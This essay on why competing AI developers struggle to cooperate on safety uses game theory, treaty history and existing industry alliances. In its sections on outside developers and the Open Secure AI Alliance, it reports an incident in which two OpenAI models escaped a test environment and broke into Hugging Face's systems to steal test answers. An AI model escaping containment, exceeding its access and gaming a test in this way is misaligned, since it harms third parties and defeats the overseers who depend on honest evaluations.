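# Building trust among AI developers: how alliances start, what they share and how they admit new members

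## Why AI developers hold back from cooperating on safety

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These leading labs compete for customers, researchers and investment, but they also face the same risks. A powerful model can behave in ways its developer never intended, and people can misuse it, for instance to break into computer systems or to work on biological weapons. Reducing these risks takes testing, research and sometimes a delayed release. A developer that spends months on this work may lose the market to rivals that press ahead.

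Cooperation on safety means that competing developers each maintain a certain level of care on the understanding that the others will too. Several developers form an alliance when they make this a standing arrangement, with shared commitments or information. A few alliances already exist, but joining one is risky because rivals may not do their part, so a developer that doubts its rivals has good reason to stay out or promise very little.

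### How competition lowers spending on safety

In most industries, customers avoid dangerous goods, courts make manufacturers pay for harm, and regulators set minimum rules. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that all three incentives are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and even its developer can measure this only roughly. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A disaster could cost more than the company responsible could pay, and regulators have trouble keeping up with the technology.

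Suppose several companies are racing to build a similar system, and one trims its testing to move faster. Its chance of finishing first goes up and everyone else's goes down, so the others trim their testing too. Each company's chance is then roughly what it was before, but every system is more dangerous. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they avoid this outcome, probably because regulation and lawsuits make their failures expensive.

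AI developers face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Some problems of this kind benefit the public, as when a price war lowers prices for customers, but a race to cut safety hurts the public as well as the companies. Developers can escape that race by agreeing on a minimum level of care while still competing over everything else.

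The argument depends on there being a real advantage to coming first. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, and they describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Competition might also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, which then became much more interested in the practice. This is one company's account of its own good influence, and Amodei grants that the race to the bottom is also "very real". In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that Anthropic could decide on its own to admit outside evaluators, but that limiting the speed of progress would need the whole industry and, eventually, other countries.

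Many people inside the labs see it the same way. In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outrun human understanding and control. It says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace deliberately. As Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. By 4 August more than 1,300 people had signed, according to US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI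 Innovation*.

Signing the open letter required little sacrifice, so it is better evidence of how lab employees see the problem than of what their employers would do once restraint cost them money. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces an early count that put the signers at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, and notes that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. The signers disagree among themselves. One Google employee, whom The Decoder quotes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan is better than reacting to a crisis in a panic. John Schulman, chief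 scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge: each lab now knows that people at the others worry about the same thing, and knows that they know it.

### Five factors that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues reduce the decision to two developers, each of which either takes care or cuts corners, and ask what would make taking care the better bet. They arrive at five factors:

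- **High trust:** each developer is confident that the other will take care.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot when both take care.
- **Low exposure:** a developer loses little if it takes care and the other doesn't.
- **Low advantage:** a developer gains little by cutting corners while the other takes care.
- **Shared downside:** both lose a lot when neither takes care.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives everyday examples. Exposure was low when the European Union restricted lead in electronics, because a manufacturer that refused to switch to lead-free solder could not sell in the EU and so posed little threat to one that switched. The advantage of not cooperating is low for a firm that makes USB connectors to its own private design, because they won't fit most devices. The accident at the Three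 Mile Island nuclear plant illustrates shared downside. After it, the American nuclear industry created and paid for a private body to evaluate its own plants.

These factors affect one another. When two labs are nearly level, a small shortcut may decide who leads, so both are more tempted to cut corners, and each knows the other is too. A lab that thinks the risks are small sees little harm in hurrying, and more cautious labs notice this and expect less cooperation from it. Trust can spiral up or down, because a developer that visibly trusts its partner more or less gives the partner a reason to do the same.

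### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would have been better off if both had kept silent. The other situation is called the trust dilemma, assurance game or stag hunt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two hunters who lose sight of each other while stalking a stag. Neither can bring it down alone, but either could give up and catch a hare without help. Each would rather have half a stag than a hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after a hare gets nothing.

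A hunter who holds back does so out of fear that the other will hold back too, not from a wish to cheat. Their game has two stable outcomes, both hunting the stag or both chasing hares, and which one they reach depends on what each believes about the other. The prisoner's dilemma has only one stable outcome, mutual betrayal.

What would get AI developers to cooperate on safety depends on whether they are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, or a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a developer holds back only because it doubts that its partner will take care, so removing that doubt is enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance doesn't help, because a developer gains by exploiting a careful partner. Changing the payoffs does help, for example through penalties or through repeated dealings in which later retaliation cancels the gain from exploiting a partner. Askell and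 colleagues note that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

Parties can fail to cooperate even when they all want to. Larson argues in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* that states with compatible preferences often fail to reach agreements because their leaders misread each other's motives.

### How much trust is enough

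Trust here means one developer's estimate of the probability that another prefers keeping a safety agreement to exploiting it. How much trust a developer needs depends on the payoffs. Suppose, for illustration, that not cooperating is worth 0 and that each partner gains 2 if both take care. A developer that takes care while its partner exploits the agreement loses 3, because it has paid for the safety work and also fallen behind.

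Call the level of trust *p*. A developer that cooperates gains 2 with probability *p* and loses 3 with probability 1 − *p*, so cooperating pays when

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, when 5*p* > 3, or *p* > 0.6.

The trust threshold is 0.6. It is above one half because a developer loses more from a mistake than it gains from a success. If two honest developers each see a 50 per cent chance that the other is honest, both will stay out, because each expects to lose half a point by joining. Both then miss the 2 points they could have gained. High trust on one side is not enough, because a developer whose trust is 0.5 will decline even if the other's is 0.9.

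An untrustworthy developer gains 2 from mutual care, as a trustworthy one does, but 3 from exploiting a careful partner. It therefore exploits even at complete trust (*p* = 1). At lower levels of trust, exploiting has an even larger advantage, so no amount of reassurance will bring it to cooperate. Trust-building can only work on trustworthy developers, but the two types look the same from outside.

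Each of the five factors has its place in this arithmetic:

| Factor | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* itself rises | The threshold stays at 0.6, but more developers clear it |
| Shared upside | Mutual care brings 4 instead of 2 | Threshold falls to about 0.43 |
| Low exposure | A partner's betrayal costs 1 instead of 3 | Threshold falls to about 0.33 |
| Shared downside | Not cooperating is worth −1 instead of 0 | Threshold falls to 0.4 |
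| Low advantage | Exploiting a partner brings 1 instead of 3 | The untrustworthy developer now prefers mutual care, and cooperates once its own trust passes 0.75 |

The model is crude. It treats care as all or nothing, whereas real developers take varying degrees of care. They may also cut corners without realising it, and partners can disagree in good faith about whether one of them has broken the agreement.

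### Which dilemma AI developers face

Commentators usually call the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, though some of what they describe is, taken literally, a trust dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a classic case: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026), writes that the labs see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", and explains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That explanation fits a trust dilemma, because in a true prisoner's dilemma a lab with such an assurance would speed up.

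In a model from the research organisation RAND, rivals are tempted to abandon caution only when the advantage gained by hurrying outweighs the danger they share. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries racing to build AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks. If either hurries, both face the extra risk. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a hasty one. If both are careful, each can expect 6. A country that hurries alone can expect 8, minus the expected harm from the shared risk. If that harm is 1, hurrying yields 7 and tempts both countries, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 3, hurrying yields only 5, and each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is too.

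*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the dangers of racing outweigh the benefits, at least for AI far beyond human ability. A race could start a war, end in loss of control, or give a few people enough power to undo democracy, so states that care about survival should prefer mutual restraint. It concludes that a state never needs to be certain its rival will hold back, and needs less confidence the worse an all-out race would be compared with mutual restraint, so even imperfect inspection could be enough.

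Both works are about countries, and the argument for a trust dilemma seems weaker when applied to companies. Loss of control threatens a company as much as anyone, but companies also answer to investors. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Whether developers face a trust dilemma probably also depends on what they would gain by cheating. A lab would gain little by breaking a promise to share a testing method, but it could gain a great deal by secretly continuing to train a model during an agreed pause.

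### Developers outside the alliance

The developers discussed so far are partners to an agreement, but many others are not. These include smaller firms, many Chinese companies, and developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They do not belong to the leading labs' joint bodies, but some of their staff clearly share the worry. Communicate's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists the French company Mistral among the employers of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

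Their absence matters first because members' care does not prevent accidents at other developers. Imagine five developers, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year if it is careless and no chance if it is careful. If all five are careless, the chance of at least one accident is about 23 per cent. If three of them form an alliance and become careful, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and nothing those three do to their own models can lower it further. An accident can also harm people or companies with no connection to the developer at fault. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI is a leading lab, so being in the top group does not guarantee that a developer is careful.

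Outsiders also pressure members to hurry. If a careless competitor takes customers from the alliance, mutual care is worth less to its members. If that value falls from 2 to 1, the trust threshold among the members rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and an alliance that barely met the old threshold may break up even though no member has done anything wrong.

This pressure depends on how far behind the outsiders are and how much the members intend to slow down. In November 2026, Abu Baker (2026) argued in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the American labs could agree among themselves to slow down for a month without risking their lead over China. A reply put the gap at about six months, because the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, had reached a level on an index of model ability that an OpenAI model first passed in April. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s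 “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and a lead of a few months is too short for that.

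## Choosing the founders: a small group or everyone at once

An organiser has to decide early whether to start with a small group or invite everyone, because the founders write an alliance's first rules. A small group can demand a lot of its members, but it leaves most of the industry outside, and an alliance of three careful developers can do nothing about accidents at a fourth and a fifth. A wide alliance includes nearly everyone, but usually on terms so light that joining changes little. Researchers who study treaties describe the choice in terms of breadth, meaning how many take part, and depth, meaning how much the agreement makes them do that they wouldn't do anyway.

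### How much trust a larger group needs

With two developers, cooperating paid when trust was above 0.6. Now suppose that *n* developers agree on something that a single breach would spoil, such as a pause in training that one member could secretly break to take the lead. A member that keeps its word gains 2 only if all of its *n* − 1 partners keep theirs, and otherwise it loses 3. If it trusts each partner at *p*, and the partners decide independently, cooperating pays when

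*p*ⁿ⁻¹ > 0.6.

Suppose every developer trusts every other at 0.9. In an alliance of five, each member has four partners, and the chance that all four keep their word is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so five can cooperate. A sixth member brings the figure down to 0.9⁵, or 0.590. Everyone then does better to stay out, including the five who would have cooperated without the sixth. The trust that each member needs in each partner rises quickly at first and then creeps towards certainty:

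| Members | Trust needed in each partner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.880 |
| 6 | 0.903 |
| 20 | 0.973 |
| 120 | 0.996 |

Who the members are matters as much as how many there are. Four developers that trust one another at 0.9 have a combined trust of 0.729, comfortably above the threshold. If they admit a fifth that they trust at only 0.7, combined trust drops to 0.51 and the agreement fails.

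The calculation probably understates the chance that all partners keep their word. AI developers face similar investors, customers and scares, so they are likely to keep or break an agreement together. If all partners always acted alike, the chance that all of them keep their word would be 0.9, however many there are. A wider alliance may also be worth more to its members, since fewer careless rivals remain outside. If mutual care brought 4 instead of 2, the threshold would be low enough for nine developers to cooperate at a trust of 0.9.

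### When an alliance can survive a breach

Many agreements can survive a breach. Suppose an alliance fails only if two or more partners cheat. At a trust of 0.9, a member with 13 partners has a 62 per cent chance that no more than one of them will cheat, so 14 developers can cooperate, compared with only five if a single breach would end the alliance. If the alliance can survive two breaches, the number rises to 23.

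In some kinds of cooperation, when one member breaks the agreement, the others lose little more than that member's contribution. Suppose members exchange descriptions of tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. If one member takes these and sends none back, the descriptions from the others are still just as useful. If each partnership brings its own gain of 2 or loss of 3, the gains and losses add up, and the trust threshold stays at 0.6 for an alliance of any size.

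Common technical standards are an even easier case, because a standard becomes more useful with every organisation that adopts it and loses little when one ignores it. Organisations can therefore join without having to trust every other member. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which maintains shared standards for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), reported 305 member organisations in October 2026, less than a year after its launch. They include Ant Group, a Chinese company.

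An organiser needs a small group mainly for agreements that one cheating member could ruin, such as a pause. Cheating by one member would not ruin a shared list of known weaknesses.

### Why deep agreements tend to stay small

Even a developer that trusts every member may prefer to stay outside the alliance, because it can benefit from a safer industry without doing its share of the work. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) worked out how far this free riding limits treaties. No world government can make a country join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that such a treaty attracts many members only when it adds little to what countries would have done separately.

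A simplified version of the model, with developers in place of countries, shows why. Ten developers each choose how much safety effort to make. Each unit of effort by any developer is worth 1 to each of the ten, because an accident anywhere would hurt them all. Making *q* units costs a developer *q*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A developer on its own stops at 1 unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. Members of an alliance also count the benefit to one another, so each makes 3 units in an alliance of three and 10 in an alliance of ten.

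| Members | Total effort | Net gain of a member | Net gain of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

All ten developers would be far better off in an alliance of ten, but it never forms. Once three have joined, a fourth would get 14 inside but already gets 15.5 outside, so it stays out. The three members stay because if one left, the other two would cut back and the leaver would be no better off. In this version of the model, the alliance stops at three even with a hundred developers.

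An alliance can grow if it asks for less. Suppose members make only a third of the effort that would be best for them jointly. All ten developers now join and make 3.3 units each. A developer that left would get 27.5 instead of 27.8, because the remaining nine would reduce their effort slightly. Total effort is 33, far short of 100 but about twice what the three demanding members and their seven free riders managed. Each member gains only slightly by staying, but the example shows that a large group making modest efforts can achieve more than a few serious members.

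The model gives equal weight to each developer's effort. But much of the danger from AI may come from whoever has the most capable system. If so, three leading labs that took great care would reduce the risk by more than the table suggests, at least until the others caught up.

### A treaty that became both wide and deep

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 looks like a counterexample to Barrett. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. About two dozen countries signed it at first, and nearly 200 are members now. It also became stricter as it grew. The original text required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 the members agreed to end it by 2000.

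Part of the explanation is that the treaty required less of some members, beyond what they already had reason to do, than it appears. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. A country in that position has little reason to free ride. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made the cuts cheaper than many had feared.

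The founders also reduced the risk of going first. The treaty bound nobody until at least eleven countries, together responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify without fear of bearing the costs almost alone. An AI alliance could quite easily do the same by having its rules take effect only once developers with a stated share of the most capable models have signed. This would help persuade developers that fear acting alone, but not those that would rather free ride.

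### Different duties for different members

A larger group may also have to settle for weaker commitments because its members differ in what they will accept. Suppose three developers would accept twelve weeks of outside testing before each release, and seven others would accept only two. A uniform rule for all ten could require at most two weeks, which gives 20 weeks of testing in total if each developer releases one model. A twelve-week rule for the three alone would give 36.

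The political scientist Michael Gilligan (2004) showed in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that this result depends on every member having the same duty. If the three can promise twelve weeks each and the seven two weeks each, all ten belong and the total is 50 weeks, because admitting a reluctant member no longer lowers what the others promise.

The Montreal Protocol did much the same for poorer countries. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could put off the cuts for ten years. China and India still held back until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund, paid for by the industrial countries, to cover the cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Breadth and depth then increased together, which is consistent with Gilligan's argument, though the protocol used money as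 well as lighter duties.

Giving members different duties works less well among companies that compete directly. A developer that tests for two weeks can release its model ten weeks before one that tests for twelve, and take its customers. Lighter duties are easier to defend for a developer whose models are well behind the leaders' than for a close rival that merely objects to testing, because the weaker developer's releases are less dangerous and threaten the leaders' business less. Some duties have to be the same for every member. For example, a pause meant to keep anyone from pulling ahead fails if one member is allowed to continue.

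### Benefits that only members get

Free riding is attractive because outsiders enjoy the benefits too. Economists call something a club good when its providers can keep outsiders from using it, as a swimming club does with its pool. James Buchanan (1965) set out the theory in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, in which members share the costs and a club keeps growing until the crowding caused by one more member outweighs the fee that member brings. An alliance that mainly produces a safer world can't keep outsiders from benefiting, but it can also offer something that only members receive.

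In the ten-developer example, a reserved benefit worth 1.5 to each member would be enough to make the fourth developer join. But staying outside becomes more attractive with every developer that joins, so a fixed benefit can start an alliance growing and then become too small to attract more members. Once nine have joined, an outsider gains from 81 units of the members' effort, and the reserved benefit would have to be worth 31.5 to bring in the tenth.

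Trade restrictions, by contrast, hurt outsiders more as membership grows. Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside it, and later restrictions covered exports to outsiders and products such as refrigerators. Each new member closed one more market to countries that stayed out. In the example, if each member's refusal to trade caused an outsider a loss of 3.5, nine members would impose the full 31.5.

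It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed to the treaty's success. Countries rarely had to apply them because almost every country joined. The threat of trade restrictions could explain that, but so could cheap substitutes and a generous fund. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases is a rough comparison. It also gave members different duties, with binding limits only for industrial countries, but it had no trade restrictions against outsiders. The United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The cuts it required would also have cost far more than those for CFCs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trade restrictions. But it suggests that lighter duties for some members are not enough to hold an expensive agreement together.

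An AI alliance could give only its members warnings of attacks, tests that are too dangerous to publish, or a certificate that large customers and insurers ask for. Withholding warnings or tests creates a problem that didn't arise with refrigerators, because a developer without them is more likely to build a dangerous model, which puts everyone at risk. A certificate avoids this problem because it rewards careful developers without keeping safety knowledge from the rest. But rivals may complain that the founders are using it to shut them out.

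### The AI alliances so far

Four alliances show how organisers have made this choice in practice, though one of them is still a plan.

| Alliance | Founders | Entry | What members take on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Ability to build or deploy the most advanced models, a safety record, three years of funding | Joint guidance and voluntary exchange of information on threats |
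| AI Alliance (2023) | IBM and Meta, with about 50 companies, universities and public bodies | Light | Joint work on open models, tools and tests |
| Open Secure AI Alliance (2026) | Nvidia, with more than 30 partners | Open invitation | Open security tools, contributed as each member chooses |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Undecided | Standards for testing, incident reports and audits |

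The Frontier Model Forum is the narrowest existing alliance of AI developers. Its four founders announced it in July 2023, in Google's *Frontier Model Forum* and parallel posts. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's director named the same six members in June 2026 in testimony to the US Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). The forum's *Publications* page, which has entries up to the end of July 2026, records no admission since.

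The Frontier Model Forum's entry rules are fairly demanding on paper. According to its *Membership* page, a company must publicly acknowledge that advanced models pose risks to public safety, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also have review processes that could delay or suspend a release, and support outside research. Most of the six were already doing some version of this, so the rules do more to determine who can join than to change what companies do after joining.

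The clearest sign of depth is an agreement of March 2025 under which members tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Members have used it, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The update also says that the forum intends to try sharing with other frontier companies. Competitors would be unlikely to exchange such material without a legal arrangement and a small group. But the forum has not gained much depth in return for the breadth it gave up. The agreement is voluntary, and the forum's budget is tiny for companies of this size. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives an operating revenue of 3 million dollars for 2025.

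One reason may be that even six members disagree about fundamentals. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five of the six. Anthropic wants a new government agency with the power to block a dangerous model. Meta rejects review before release and warns that the United States could lose its lead through a delay of even a month. A common rule on releases would have to satisfy both companies. Gilligan's solution would help little here, because Meta is a direct rival of the others, not a small developer that needs more time.

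The AI Alliance instead started with a large group. IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023 with AMD, Intel, Hugging Face, NASA, Yale and dozens of others to promote the open development of AI. Members of such a group can build shared tests and tools without trusting one another much. But the Alliance was never likely to restrain the most advanced developers, because Meta was its only member among the companies then leading the field. A developer can belong to both kinds of alliance, as Meta did when it later joined the Frontier Model Forum.

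The Open Secure AI Alliance grew out of an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that the company then turned to Z.ai's GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Nvidia launched the alliance a week after the source of the attack became known, to give defenders open tools that they control. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 inaugural partners, including Microsoft and several makers of open-weight models.

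Eight days later the alliance had more than 120 members, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). It could grow that fast because members have to do little. They choose which software to contribute. Microsoft contributed a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Amazon contributed a language for specifying what a program may do. The alliance has also proposed a confidential exchange of reports on security incidents.

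Many members, such as Visa and BlackRock, mainly use AI and don't build advanced models. Including them helps security, since users see attacks that developers miss, but it also means the alliance covers less of the danger than one might expect from 120 members. If the alliance tried to make an agreement that a single breach would ruin, each member would need to trust every other at 0.996. Nothing it has done so far depends on that level of trust.

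### A smaller group among the forum's members

Three members of the Frontier Model Forum, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are now planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed earlier that month that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

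The plan goes further than anything the forum does. According to 李's Chinese account of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also specify how labs are to carry out promises they have so far made voluntarily. This would deepen their commitments, because a vague promise allows a lab to do very little. The model is FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers in the United States and can fine or expel its members. As Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the planned authority's powers are still undecided. Without any, it could end up as a second forum.

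A group of three requires less trust than a group of six, since each member needs to trust the others at about 0.77 rather than 0.90. It also leaves out the company most opposed to such rules. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea. The three had originally wanted a body under government oversight, but that plan stalled when Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, and the White House told the labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

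The drawback is that Meta and many developers of open-weight models would fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Membership rules are undecided, and the founders don't fully agree with one another. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Google would have developers certify their own models before a major release, under a government-supervised body, and that OpenAI's proposals leave open whether anyone should be able to halt such a release. News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no sign of a launch.

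At the end of September, a slightly wider group agreed with the White House on a four-point commitment that includes independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The group was Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it included the two companies whose leaders had opposed the earlier plan. The commitment is only morally binding.

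## Choosing low-stakes issues to begin with

The founders of an alliance can begin with a low-stakes issue, one where a partner's breach would do them little harm, and go on to harder issues later. A limit on development would probably reduce the danger most, but one cheating member could ruin it, so developers that only half trust one another won't sign it.

### The Foresight Institute's proposal

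In AI this advice goes back at least to 2018, when the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, held a strategy meeting on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain took part. The meeting's report, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2018), advised those involved to cooperate early on "concrete issues with lower stakes". It suggested shared frameworks, teaching materials and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing results).

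The hope behind starting with low-stakes issues was that early cooperation would leave behind precedents and infrastructure for later. The infrastructure could be a contract that lets rivals exchange information, or knowing whom to call at another company. It is useful whether or not the partners turn out to be honest. A precedent is a record of partners keeping their word, and it helps only if behaviour on small matters predicts behaviour on large ones. The recommendation is only a few sentences long and leaves open whether it does, but economists have studied the question in some detail.

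### A procedure for ranking issues

An organiser can compare issues by what a breach would cost, how easily members could detect one, how useful the issue is to small developers, and how much capability spillover it brings. Capability spillover is the degree to which shared safety work also helps the recipient build more powerful systems. Adding up scores for the four would be a mistake, because no amount of usefulness makes up for a breach that ruins an honest member. It is safer to take them in order:

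1. Break each issue into specific acts. "Incident reporting" could mean agreeing on a form, or sending rivals an account of every failure.
2. Estimate what a member would lose if it did its part and a partner didn't. Postpone anything that would be hard to recover from.
3. Postpone issues with a large capability spillover too, or confine them to a small group.
4. Rank the rest by how easily members can check one another, and settle ties in favour of small developers.

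When an alliance chooses its first issue, being able to check a promise matters more than the promise's usefulness, because members learn nothing about one another from a promise that nobody can check. Benefits to small developers also matter, because an alliance that hopes to admit them later needs something to offer them. A ready-made test, for example, helps a firm with five safety researchers more than it helps Google.

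The table applies the procedure to six candidates, ordered from earliest to latest. The ratings are rough judgements, and an organiser might well disagree with some.

| Issue | Cost of a breach | Checking | Use to small developers | Capability spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Almost none | Very easy | Moderate | None |
| Format for incident reports | Low | Easy | High | Almost none |
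| Safety benchmarks | Low | Fairly easy | High | Some |
| Outside audits | Moderate | Fairly easy | Mixed, as audits are expensive | Low |
| Exchanging model evaluations | Moderate to high | Hard | High | High |
| Limits on development | Very high | Very hard | Low | None |

Agreeing on a shared vocabulary is a modest first step that can prevent disputes. If two developers mean different things by "incident", each can believe that it has kept an agreement and that the other has broken it. Duettmann and colleagues warned that inconsistent terms cause needless disagreements and hide real ones. They also noted that a Western definition of "good" AI might refer to human rights in a way that a Chinese one would not. Technical terms are therefore probably an easier place to start than moral ones.

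A common format for incident reports would specify what a developer records after a failure, such as the model involved and the safeguard that didn't work. Members can agree on the format early because a blank form is harmless. They can start exchanging completed reports later, since these may reveal to rivals what a new model can do and may expose the developer to lawsuits.

A developer would probably breach an agreement on benchmarks by training its model on the test questions to get a better score. This does the others little harm, and whoever runs the test can catch it by keeping some questions secret. Breaches matter more with audits, because a developer that spends weeks with an auditor loses time to a partner that skips the audit. Anyone can find out whether an auditor came, but it is harder to tell how thorough the work was. Before agreeing to audits, developers could share advice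 on how to choose and instruct auditors, which takes much less effort.

Model evaluations test what a model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon. They are among the most valuable but also most awkward things to share. A rival can learn from the results about an ability that is dangerous but also profitable, and safety work is often hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. Two leading labs have nonetheless tested each other's models.

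The easiest issues tend to do the least for safety, but red teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weak points, is an exception. Sharing good methods for it would probably improve safety a good deal at little risk. The same goes for protecting models from theft, although developers find this harder to discuss because the details of their defences are sensitive. An organiser who wants to achieve more than a shared glossary might look at these two issues first.

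The existing alliances have followed roughly this order. The Frontier Model Forum started with joint guidance and then moved to sharing information about threats. The planned Standards Authority, whose founders already know one another from the forum, would start in the middle of the table.

### What a trial reveals about a partner

In the payoffs used earlier, mutual care is worth 2, being exploited loses 3 and exploiting a partner gains 3. A developer that sees a 50 per cent chance that its partner is honest expects to lose half a point at full stakes, so it declines. It could instead propose a trial at one tenth of the stakes, followed by one last round at full stakes if the trial goes well. It can lose at most 0.3 in the trial.

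A cheat can exploit the trial and gain 0.3, after which nobody will deal with it, or it can behave well, gain 0.2, and exploit its partner at full stakes in the next round for a gain of 3. If it values a gain in the next round at *d* times the same gain now, with *d* between 0 and 1, waiting is worth 0.2 + 3*d*. This is more than 0.3 whenever *d* exceeds 1/30, so almost any cheat will wait. It then passes the trial just as an honest developer would, so trust stays at 0.5 and the full agreement is still worth −0.5.

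The jump from a tenth to full stakes is what makes waiting attractive. Suppose the stakes grow by a factor *g* each round instead. When they stand at *s*, a cheat can take 3*s* now, or take 2*s* now and 3*dgs* in the next round. It has no reason to wait as long as

*g* ≤ 1/(3*d*).

| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Fastest growth that exposes a cheat early | Raises needed to go from a tenth to full stakes |
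|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.33 times | 2 |
| 0.20 | 1.67 times | 5 |
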